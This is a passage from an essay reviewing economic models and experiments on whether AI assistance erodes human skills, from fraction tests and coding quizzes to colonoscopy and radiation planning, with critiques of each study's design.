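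If work done with AI instead gave half as much practice as work done alone, the best use in the worked case would rise to 0.31 and long-run output to 1.06, so the steady-state loss would disappear. But skill would settle at 0.84, slightly lower than when AI-assisted work gave no practice, because the worker would use AI far more. If AI-assisted work gave three-quarters as much practice, skill would settle at about 0.90, higher than in the original case but still below 1.

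*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models two broad abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. AI can strengthen or weaken each ability and the links between them, so the model can produce decline or improvement depending on the values chosen. The paper describes irreversible decline as a hypothesis because there is no long-run evidence. The model is too flexible to predict which way things will go, but it shows that Caosun and Aral built the direction of the effect into their model as an assumption.

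Their model also counts everything a worker produces as the worker's gain. If the employer keeps most of the extra output and the worker bears the whole loss of skill, the worker could be worse off even in deployments that are beneficial under the model.

### When help replaces effort

In Caosun and Aral's equations, delegation removes practice directly. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), AI assistance acts through how hard people choose to work. Skill, effort and AI assistance all contribute to a task, but effort is tiring, so people stop when a little more effort would no longer be worth it. They stop sooner if AI does more. At any given level of skill, more assistance never lowers output. But people also build skill through effort, and skill fades.

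In an invented example, output depends on the sum of a person's effort, skill and AI assistance. Each unit of that total produces 1 unit of output up to a total of 10, and half a unit after that. A person values avoiding a unit of effort as much as 0.8 units of output, so they add no effort once the total reaches 10. Skill contributes 8 units to the total for skilled people and 0 for unskilled people. Unskilled people become skilled at a yearly rate of 0.02 plus 0.1 for each unit of effort, and skilled people lose their skill at a yearly rate of 0.5.

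| AI assistance | Effort by the unskilled | Share of people who are skilled | Average output | Average output minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 67% | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 55% | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 39% | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 4% | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 12 | 0 | 4% | 11.2 | 11.2 |

As assistance increases from 7 to 10 units, a skilled person's output rises from 12.5 to 14 and an unskilled person's stays at 10. Average output still falls, because hardly anyone remains skilled. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. As with feeds, a two-week test would miss the decline.

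The last column shows that people in this example are better off at 10 units of assistance than at 7, because they no longer have to work hard. Lower output and lower skill are bad for an employer, and perhaps for customers, but the people themselves may prefer the easier life. Aouad and colleagues report that welfare, with effort taken into account, can also fall in some cases. They also find that output can drop among people who look ahead. This is consistent with Caosun and Aral's result about the foresighted worker, who may accept lower output later in return for an easier or more productive start.

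The paradox arises only when skills fade quickly. If people hardly ever forget, almost everyone eventually becomes skilled, and more assistance simply helps. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the paradox more with new and advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar code library, than with foundational ones.

They find a separate problem when AI is unreliable. Suppose a correct result is worth 1, doing the task properly takes effort worth 0.3, and the user cannot tell whether the AI's answer is right. If the AI is right 60% of the time, doing the work anyway adds 0.4 on average, so the user does it and the task always succeeds. If the AI improves to 80%, doing the work adds only 0.2, which is less than the effort, so the user stops and the success rate drops from 100% to 80%.

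An expert who can spot the AI's failures steps in only for the 20% of tasks it gets wrong. All the expert's tasks then succeed, and the expert keeps practising on the cases the AI can't handle. Novices get no such practice because they can't tell which cases those are. This is a second way for a population to split into skilled and unskilled groups. It seems more plausible than the first because it requires only that experts are better at checking the AI's work.

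### Knowledge that everyone draws on

A worker who thinks ahead can protect their own interests, but may have no reason to protect other people's. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community in which good decisions need both general knowledge that everyone shares, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge about one case, such as a patient's symptoms. In the basic model, context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, just as a doctor who has recorded every symptom can't treat a disease nobody understands.

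People who work something out themselves learn about their own case and add a little to what everyone knows. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system, and if they write up the solution, strangers benefit for years. Each person's contribution to this shared knowledge is too small to affect their own results, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to try.

The stock of general knowledge, *X*, measures how precisely the community understands a world that keeps changing:

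1/*X*(next period) = 1/(*X* + *N*) + *Σ*²

*N* is the new knowledge that everyone's effort adds, and *Σ*² is how much the world changes each period, which makes old knowledge less useful. With *Σ*² = 0.1 and *N* = 5, a stock of 5 stays at 5. Effort raises it to 10, and the change in the world brings it back to 5, since 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5.

When an AI system starts giving people accurate advice about their own cases, they need less effort to decide well, so they put in less. If *N* halves to 2.5 and stays there, the stock of general knowledge settles at about 3.9. But *N* may fall further, because people gain less from studying their own cases when the stock shrinks, and so they try less hard. If effort responds strongly enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

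Everyone in the model behaves rationally and gains from the AI's advice, given what the community knows at the time. But they can all end up worse off because of what earlier users stopped contributing to that knowledge. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, welfare generally rises with the accuracy of the AI's advice up to a point and then falls. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

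The collapse of general knowledge to zero depends on the assumption that AI contributes none. Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's role in designing new proteins, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. When they let AI generate knowledge without human effort, the stock no longer falls to zero, although a low-knowledge trap can remain as long as AI is an imperfect substitute for people. They also let AI improve the pooling of human knowledge and find similar dynamics if the improvement is not too large. Real assistants both explain textbook medicine and advise on one person's rash, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

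Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's cohorts are identical and do not overlap, and argues that adding overlap would change its stability results. In the model, knowledge passes between cohorts only through the public stock, and no older colleagues explain things to beginners. Such colleagues could slow a collapse considerably, but could not prevent one indefinitely if the beginners never learned enough to replace them.

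The model implies a drastic policy. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, a government would ban AI agents until public knowledge had recovered past the tipping point, then permanently cap the accuracy of AI advice. A cap would mean knowingly giving some patients worse advice today to help later ones. Nobody has estimated where the tipping point or the best level of accuracy lies, so a government that tried this could easily do more harm than good. Paying people to publish what they learn would address the same problem without making the advice worse.

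The decline of Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, is the closest real example. Catrinescu reports that it received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The fall began before AI assistants existed but sped up after ChatGPT appeared. Fewer questions doesn't always mean less shared knowledge, since the thousandth question about how to reverse a list adds nothing to what programmers know. Shared knowledge does suffer when someone fixes a rare bug with an assistant's help and never writes it up, but a count of questions can't show how often this happens.

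## Experiments that take the assistant away

Caosun and Aral assume that using AI never builds skill, and many of their results depend on it. Researchers can test this assumption by giving some people an assistant and then taking it away. The basic experiment has three steps:

1. Assign people at random to practise with or without an assistant.
2. Let everyone practise the same kind of task.
3. Remove the assistant and give everyone the same test.

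Random assignment makes average starting ability (*K*₀ in Fan's notation) about the same in both groups, so any difference in average *K*₁ is an estimate of how much the assistant changed what people learned. People who practised with the assistant can therefore improve and still have a lower average *K*₁ than the other group.

Each result applies to one assistant, one task and one length of practice. The control group usually gets little or no help, so most of these experiments don't show whether an AI assistant is any worse than a textbook answer key.

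### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

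| Experiment | People analysed | Solved on the test: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result has a selection problem. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to make sure that everyone left could do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions. If the researchers had removed 26% of the AI group too, and all the extra people removed had scored zero on the test, the AI group's average would have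 been about 75% and the gap would have vanished. That assumption is extreme, but the possible bias is large enough that the first experiment can't establish much by itself.

The second experiment fixed this by having everyone start with three easy problems, unaided. The researchers excluded people who got all three wrong. Together with the attention check, this removed about 12% of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to those problems and took it away before the test, so that both groups lost something. The gap shrank to six percentage points, or 0.20 standard deviations, but was still statistically significant. It was about the same size among people who had solved all three (78% against 85%).

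The difference in skipping was not significant this time. The claim that AI reduces persistence therefore depends mainly on the first experiment, which had uneven exclusions, and the third. The third experiment used reading passages from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The AI group skipped roughly 20 of 255 test questions, and the control group skipped two or three of 249. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

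The groups received different instructions. In the second experiment, the researchers strongly encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time. People who had been copying answers from the AI sidebar may not have had a pen ready when it was removed. In the third, the control group's sidebar gave general advice on reading questions, such as eliminating wrong answers, which people could remember after it was gone. These differences could account for part of a six-point or even a 13-point gap. One of the three fraction test problems also exactly repeated a practice problem, so the test partly measured memory for that problem.

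Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. Instant answers may change how long people expect a problem to take, so that working alone feels harder than before. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither.

### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

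After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved on the test | Change from pretest | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 points | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | +1 point | 7% |

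People chose how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues caution that the link between asking for answers, rather than hints, and poorer learning is not necessarily causal. Those who never used the assistant practised alone, much as the control group did, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the test problems. They can't have learned more about fractions from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less determined. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but the pretest had only three easy problems, which are a crude measure of ability and a worse one of determination.

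Researchers have to assign hints at random to find out whether they protect learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that did this with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in about fifty mathematics classes in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work, describes three groups. One practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another with a version that used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and the third with only traditional resources such as the textbook.

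KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the main results:

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with control | Later exam without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% more | About the same |

The 17% is a relative drop, equal to 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly five marks out of 100. That is a modest loss for one exam, but a few sessions were enough to cause it.

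Practice scores would have been a poor guide to learning here. A school that judged the software by problems solved would have chosen either version over the textbook, but one version lowered exam results. The other, the guided tutor, more than doubled students' success in practice but left their exam results unchanged.

The researchers assigned the guided tutor at random, so the trial gives much stronger evidence that the tutor's design prevented the loss than the comparison of answer-seekers and hint-seekers does. It doesn't isolate the effect of the hints, because the tutor also included teachers' input. The researchers assigned whole classes, which makes the trial less precise than one that assigned 1,000 students separately, and they tested one subject in one school. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports a later chess-club trial that fits the same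 pattern. Players who could ask an AI tutor for help at will improved by 30%, while those who got only controlled, automatic help improved by 64%.

### Developers learning a new library

Unlike schoolchildren, programmers at work are mainly supposed to finish the job rather than learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as displaying a timer while other functions run.

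Participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as possible. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could produce the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it. The researchers left out questions on writing code because AI or a quick search can easily fix syntax errors. They wanted to test the skills a person needs to supervise AI-written code.

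Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. This gap is 0.74 standard deviations, a large effect. It was widest on questions about debugging, perhaps because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The true saving may have been a little larger, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task and would have needed longer to finish it. Even so, the AI group learned less without clearly working faster, which is a worse trade-off than the one in Caosun and Aral's model.

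Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
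| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well as the control group and finished almost as fast as those who had AI write everything. That row is probably the table's best basis for advice, because the 86% score comes from only two people, who may simply have been good programmers. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the scores. People in the third row, who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code, took longest and learned least, which is a reason not to judge people by how busy they look.

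Goedecke's blog post *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions whether the study proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as some readers have assumed. It doesn't prove this, because the participants were not slower on average and the quiz tested how much they had learned about an unfamiliar library. Nobody measured whether they had become worse at the Python they already knew. In the terms used for the child with the calculator, the result is evidence of a skill failing to form.

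In the study's first pilot, 35% of the group who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment service and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside AI, and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators, but some people may have ignored the request. Cheating in the control group during practice would make the groups more alike, while cheating on the test could distort the result in either direction.

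### Puzzles, and an essay study with brain recordings

Two experiments with logic puzzles varied the help people could get. In both, people used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with optional help, then alone again. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, and it revealed the position of one or more objects in exchange for points.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price for 124 people. The table shows how many more objects per minute each group placed correctly in the final phase than in the first.

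| Condition | Average requests | Gain in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 1.95 |
| Help at 0.18 points per request | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Help at 0.10 points per request | 6.67 | 1.32 |

All three groups improved, and the group with the cheapest help improved least. This is what one would expect if help displaces practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the first and last rows meets only a lenient statistical standard (*p* < 0.10 on a one-sided test, where researchers usually require 0.05 on a two-sided one). Accuracy in the final phase was also about the same in all conditions, though people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

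When Wu and colleagues used people's speed and accuracy in the middle phase to predict how they would do alone, the prediction was too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who had not. A manager who judged staff by their assisted performance would make the same mistake.

The other puzzle experiment varied how much the help revealed. Six objects can go in 720 different orders. Revealing one position leaves 120, and revealing three leaves six. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found no sign among 132 people that the smaller hint was better for learning, even though it leaves more work to do. In the final phase, those offered one position did somewhat worse than the control group (*p* = 0.08), while those offered three did about as well as it did.

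This counts against the simple rule that less help means more learning. But a revealed position is part of the answer, and unlike a teacher's hint, it doesn't explain how to find the rest. Results within the three-position group also varied widely. People who started with above-average skill finished at 5.19 correct objects per minute, compared with 2.63 for the others. Without AI, the corresponding figures were 4.82 and 3.36. If that pattern is real, generous help may widen the gap between strong and weak learners, but each of these subgroups contained only about 20 people.

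Wu and colleagues also matched people who used the help heavily with non-users who had performed similarly at the start. The heavy users later placed 4.15 objects correctly per puzzle, compared with 4.99 for their matches, and took about 37 seconds longer. Light users did at least as well as their matches. Matching on early scores can't remove differences in motivation, which is also a weakness of the comparison between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

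*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 MIT study by Kosmyna and colleagues, is much better known than any of these. It used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp while people wrote essays with or without an AI assistant. Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples, and Wu and colleagues cite it as related evidence that AI may reduce mental engagement and weaken later unaided performance.

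EEG can add evidence about what happens during the work, which a test score can't provide. But cognitive offloading would reduce brain activity during assisted writing even if it did no harm, just as an adult using a calculator presumably thinks less hard about multiplication. To learn whether people have become worse writers, researchers have to look at what they later write alone, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of that. The study justifies larger trials, but it is a poor basis for claims about brain damage.

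### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used a similar design and got the opposite result. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on it. All the students could use sources such as Google and Wikipedia, and some could also use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a short test without help, and came back about a week later to take a second test and write another essay, also without help.

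Students with access to ChatGPT scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, where the control group averaged 56.3%. They were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Both differences equal 0.27 standard deviations. Only about two-thirds of the students with access used ChatGPT, and their estimated gain on the first test is about ten points. Their second essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question, but the improvement in overall quality was too small to distinguish from chance.

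The average gains amount to a third of a question on the first test, which had five questions, and half a question on the second, which had ten. Students who had been allowed AI were also more likely to cheat on the first test. About 5% of the control group admitted to cheating or were seen doing it by proctors, and the rate was nearly 13 percentage points higher in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this difference could explain up to about a third of the gain on that test. The students attended a selective college, and those in the lowest quarter by grades or admissions scores gained almost nothing.

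Students with and without ChatGPT both spent about 33 minutes on the task, but those with it spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more. The session was fixed at an hour, and Contractor and Reyes point out that students elsewhere often use AI to finish sooner. Students who stop once they have a draft won't do the extra reading.

The researchers had an AI model classify the students' ChatGPT conversations. About half the users worked with the AI, mostly asking for explanations, and about a third got it to do the work. The second group's first essays were much better than the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were no better. Their knowledge scores were 0.33 standard deviations above the control group's on the first test and 0.19 above on the second, though the second difference could be due to chance. So there is no sign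 that outsourcing the essay left them knowing less than students who had no AI, though here too students chose how to use the tool.

This is not an isolated positive result. Contractor and Reyes compare their own with 13 other randomised trials on students, all with an unassisted test and a control group without AI:

- In Sierra Leone, the LearnLM Team put Google's Gemini, in a mode called Guided Learning, into half of the weekly mathematics lessons in some classes for eight weeks. Across 1,763 students, test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations.
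- In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues gave secondary school students teacher-guided English practice with a chatbot. Scores rose by 0.24 on an English test and 0.21 on the school's regular exam. The sessions took place after school, so extra teaching time may account for some of this.
- In Berlin, Fischer and colleagues gave university students an AI tutor based on their economics textbook. Exam scores rose by 0.34 with immediate access. When students first had to read alone for ten minutes, the gain was 0.13, which could be chance.
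- In Munich, Bassner and colleagues found that a scaffolded tutor and ordinary ChatGPT both raised performance on a programming exercise. Neither raised or lowered scores on a later unaided test by a clear amount.

The average across all the estimates Contractor and Reyes list, including their own, is a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. This counts against the view that AI always harms learning, but the average depends on which trials are included. Contractor and Reyes left out studies of working professionals and general online participants, which excludes the negative results from Shen and Tamkin and from Liu and colleagues. Their list also omits a randomised trial of undergraduates by Barcaui, which Liu and colleagues cite as showing lasting losses after coursework with AI. An average over a guided lesson in Freetown and an open chatbot in Turkey also doesn't predict the effect of either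 one elsewhere.

### Why the results differ

The table puts the main results on one scale, in standard deviations. These aren't strictly comparable across tests and populations, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Experiment | What the assistant could do | What the later test measured | Effect on unassisted score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solve fractions | Solving fractions | −0.20 |
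| Shen and Tamkin | Write and fix code | Understanding and debugging similar code | −0.74 |
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Solve mathematics problems | Mathematics | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Give hints | Mathematics | −0.01 |
| Contractor and Reyes, after a week | Explain a topic and draft an essay | Knowledge of the topic | +0.27 |
| Fischer and colleagues, immediate access | Explain a textbook | Knowledge of the textbook | +0.34 |

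In the experiments with clear losses, the assistant could do what the test later measured. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem misses practice with fractions. A student who has ChatGPT draft an essay on CRISPR misses practice in writing but may have learned about CRISPR from the draft, and the multiple-choice test covered only CRISPR. This is close to the earlier condition for deskilling, that the offloaded work would have built or maintained the skill. It also suggests that one session could help one ability and harm another. The second essays at Middlebury were a partial check on writing, and they showed no overall harm.

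The experiments also gave people different reasons to make an effort. The Middlebury students knew they would have to demonstrate what they had learned, and correct answers earned them tickets in a cash lottery. Participants in the fraction experiments got the same pay whatever they did. The developers knew a quiz was coming, but they were paid a flat fee and told to hurry. Hurrying is normal at work, so the developers' result may be the better guide to what happens when an employer wants more output per hour.

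Guidance from a teacher or from the software also seems to help. The best evidence comes from trials, such as the Turkish one, that randomly assigned people to different versions of the help. In another such trial, with 95 undergraduates, Hou and colleagues found a gain of 0.86 with a structured way of asking questions and 0.09 without it, but the trial was too small to estimate the difference precisely.

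None of these explanations covers every case. The scaffolded tutor in Munich produced no more learning than ordinary ChatGPT, and students in Berlin who had to read first did no better than those given immediate access. Overlap between the assistant's work and the test raises the risk of a loss but evidently doesn't guarantee one. Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave novice programmers aged 10 to 17 an AI that wrote code for them, and the novices' unaided scores afterwards were about the same as the control group's and may have been higher a week later.

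### What the removal design misses

Practice in the fraction and reading experiments lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. The researchers say they don't know whether the effect would last an hour or grow over months of daily use. It could grow if people get used to instant answers, or fade as they learn when to ask for help. The eight-week trial in Sierra Leone found a gain, so longer use doesn't necessarily cause harm, but that trial tested a guided tool in a classroom. Evidence from workplaces covers longer periods, but usually without random assignment.

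Low stakes are a more serious problem for the findings on persistence. If pay is fixed, skipping a tedious fraction is sensible, and a person who skips one in an online survey may work hard at the same sum when measuring a kitchen. Low stakes alone can't explain the gap between the groups, because both faced the same incentives, but they make it hard to tell whether AI reduced people's ability or only their willingness to try. In the second fraction experiment, the AI group scored six points lower when skips counted as wrong answers. On the problems people attempted, it got about 79% right and the control group 83%, so some of the six-point gap comes from skipping.

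Losing the assistant without warning could also be disruptive in itself. Taking a sidebar away from the control group was a reasonable attempt to address this, but losing three worked examples they had already seen is much less annoying than losing an assistant that answers everything. The control group had also just solved 11 problems unaided, so they were warmed up and could have done better on the test even if both groups had equal ability. Giving everyone a few unaided problems before the test, or testing them the next day, would help to separate a cold start from a real difference in learning. The tests a week later at Middlebury avoided this problem, and the Turkish exam probably did so in part, since it covered a topic that students had practised over a whole session.

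Finally, many users may never have to work without an assistant, in which case a lower score without one might matter no more than being slow at long division. Liu and colleagues respond that fractions and reading are foundations for algebra and critical reasoning. That is a good argument about children, but their participants were paid online volunteers, most of whom could already do simple fractions.

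Shen and Tamkin's stronger answer is that people who always have an assistant still need to notice when it is wrong, and they chose their quiz questions for that reason. But a developer who can't explain an error in Trio without help might find it quickly by asking the assistant, and the quiz would count that developer as unable to find it. A more direct test would let both groups keep the assistant, plant faults in the code it produces, and count how many each group catches before the program runs.

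## Skills at work over months and years

Most experiments that take an assistant away last between a few minutes and a few weeks, while people use tools at work for years. Over that time, "deskilling" can mean different things. A doctor who used to spot small growths in the bowel and now misses them has lost a skill. A trainee who has always relied on software to spot them may never develop that skill. A doctor who spots fewer growths but has become better at judging which ones are dangerous has exchanged one skill for another.

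Researchers who want to know whether people have lost a skill have to test the same people unaided before and after they use the tool. If the question is whether learners failed to develop a skill, researchers need to compare them with similar learners who didn't use the tool. If people may have traded one skill for another, researchers have to test both.

### Doctors who found fewer growths

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced such a system as part of a trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the AI-free days to test whether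 doctors who regularly worked with AI had become worse without it.

A study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before an AI system arrived with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

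Some of the fall could be due to a change in which patients were examined. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people off their waiting lists. They performed 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as anaemia, but they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients.

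The results on AI days add to this doubt. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by an average of eight percentage points. In Poland, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they began using it, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. The doctors may have become so much worse that AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them were already performing below their normal standard on AI-free days.

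The fall was also surprisingly fast. The study included only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per doctor. A doctor with 28 years' experience probably doesn't forget what an adenoma looks like that quickly, but might well search less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they had AI. If the cause is reduced attention, the effect may be reversible.

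A Norwegian trial offers some evidence on how using AI affects doctors' skills. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

| Doctors | What they had to find | Alone, before AI | With AI | Alone, later |
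|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | An adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group became significantly better or worse at working alone. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappears once the analysis accounts for who did the colonoscopies, because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few of them in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days.

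This is reassuring, but the trial has gaps. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have largely ignored it, which would make it unlikely to reduce their skill. Their results are also compatible with a fall of about five points. For the less experienced group, an average of nearly a year and a half passed between the first and last phases, and some of them might have improved more in that time without AI. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI.

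A three-year study at one Japanese centre, by Okumura and colleagues, also found no decline in unaided detection. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% improved, while the others stayed about the same. The study team included developers of the AI system. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in this study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. That would be a problem with using the tool rather than a loss of unaided skill.

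The Polish doctors may have exchanged one skill for another. In a letter with the same title as the original study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

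The Polish data give this idea little support. If doctors had become better at finding the growths that matter, they might have found more advanced adenomas, but the average barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy. These figures are too imprecise to rule out an improvement, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In a reply to the letters, they describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

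### Cancer specialists who felt their intuition fading

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. The AI tool, which the paper calls RadPlan, proposes how to deliver a high dose to a tumour while sparing healthy tissue, and staff review and adjust the plan. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

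Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better, but some staff noticed changes in how they worked. A dosimetrist, a specialist who draws up treatment plans, used to make three or four candidate plans by hand but now often stopped after one or two. A senior oncologist said "My intuition is rusting", and explained that they now sensed less often that a plan was bad. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

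The evidence that the staff had lost skill is thin. It consists mostly of self-reports, and people can misjudge how fast they used to work. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to. But this exercise was informal and very small, and there was no comparison group of staff who had kept planning by hand.

The observations of behaviour are more convincing. Staff who make fewer candidate plans get less practice, whether or not they have lost skill yet. Making fewer may also be sensible, since the plans remained acceptable and patients benefit from faster treatment. Some staff took precautions against losing skill. One made at least one plan a week without RadPlan, and another ran a weekly contest to predict its output. A hospital could test whether these precautions work by timing these people and their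 colleagues making the same plan without RadPlan.

Ehsan and colleagues also noticed that veterans seemed to know when to distrust RadPlan, while less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too much on complex cases. A new dosimetrist who has planned few treatments by hand has less skill to lose, but may never learn to judge when RadPlan is wrong.

### Programmers who were still learning

Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on puzzles and enter contests that give them a rating, as in chess. Anyone can join, and nobody supervises. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,480 also appeared on the rosters of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics, whose supervised finals prohibit AI, as do their qualifying rounds.

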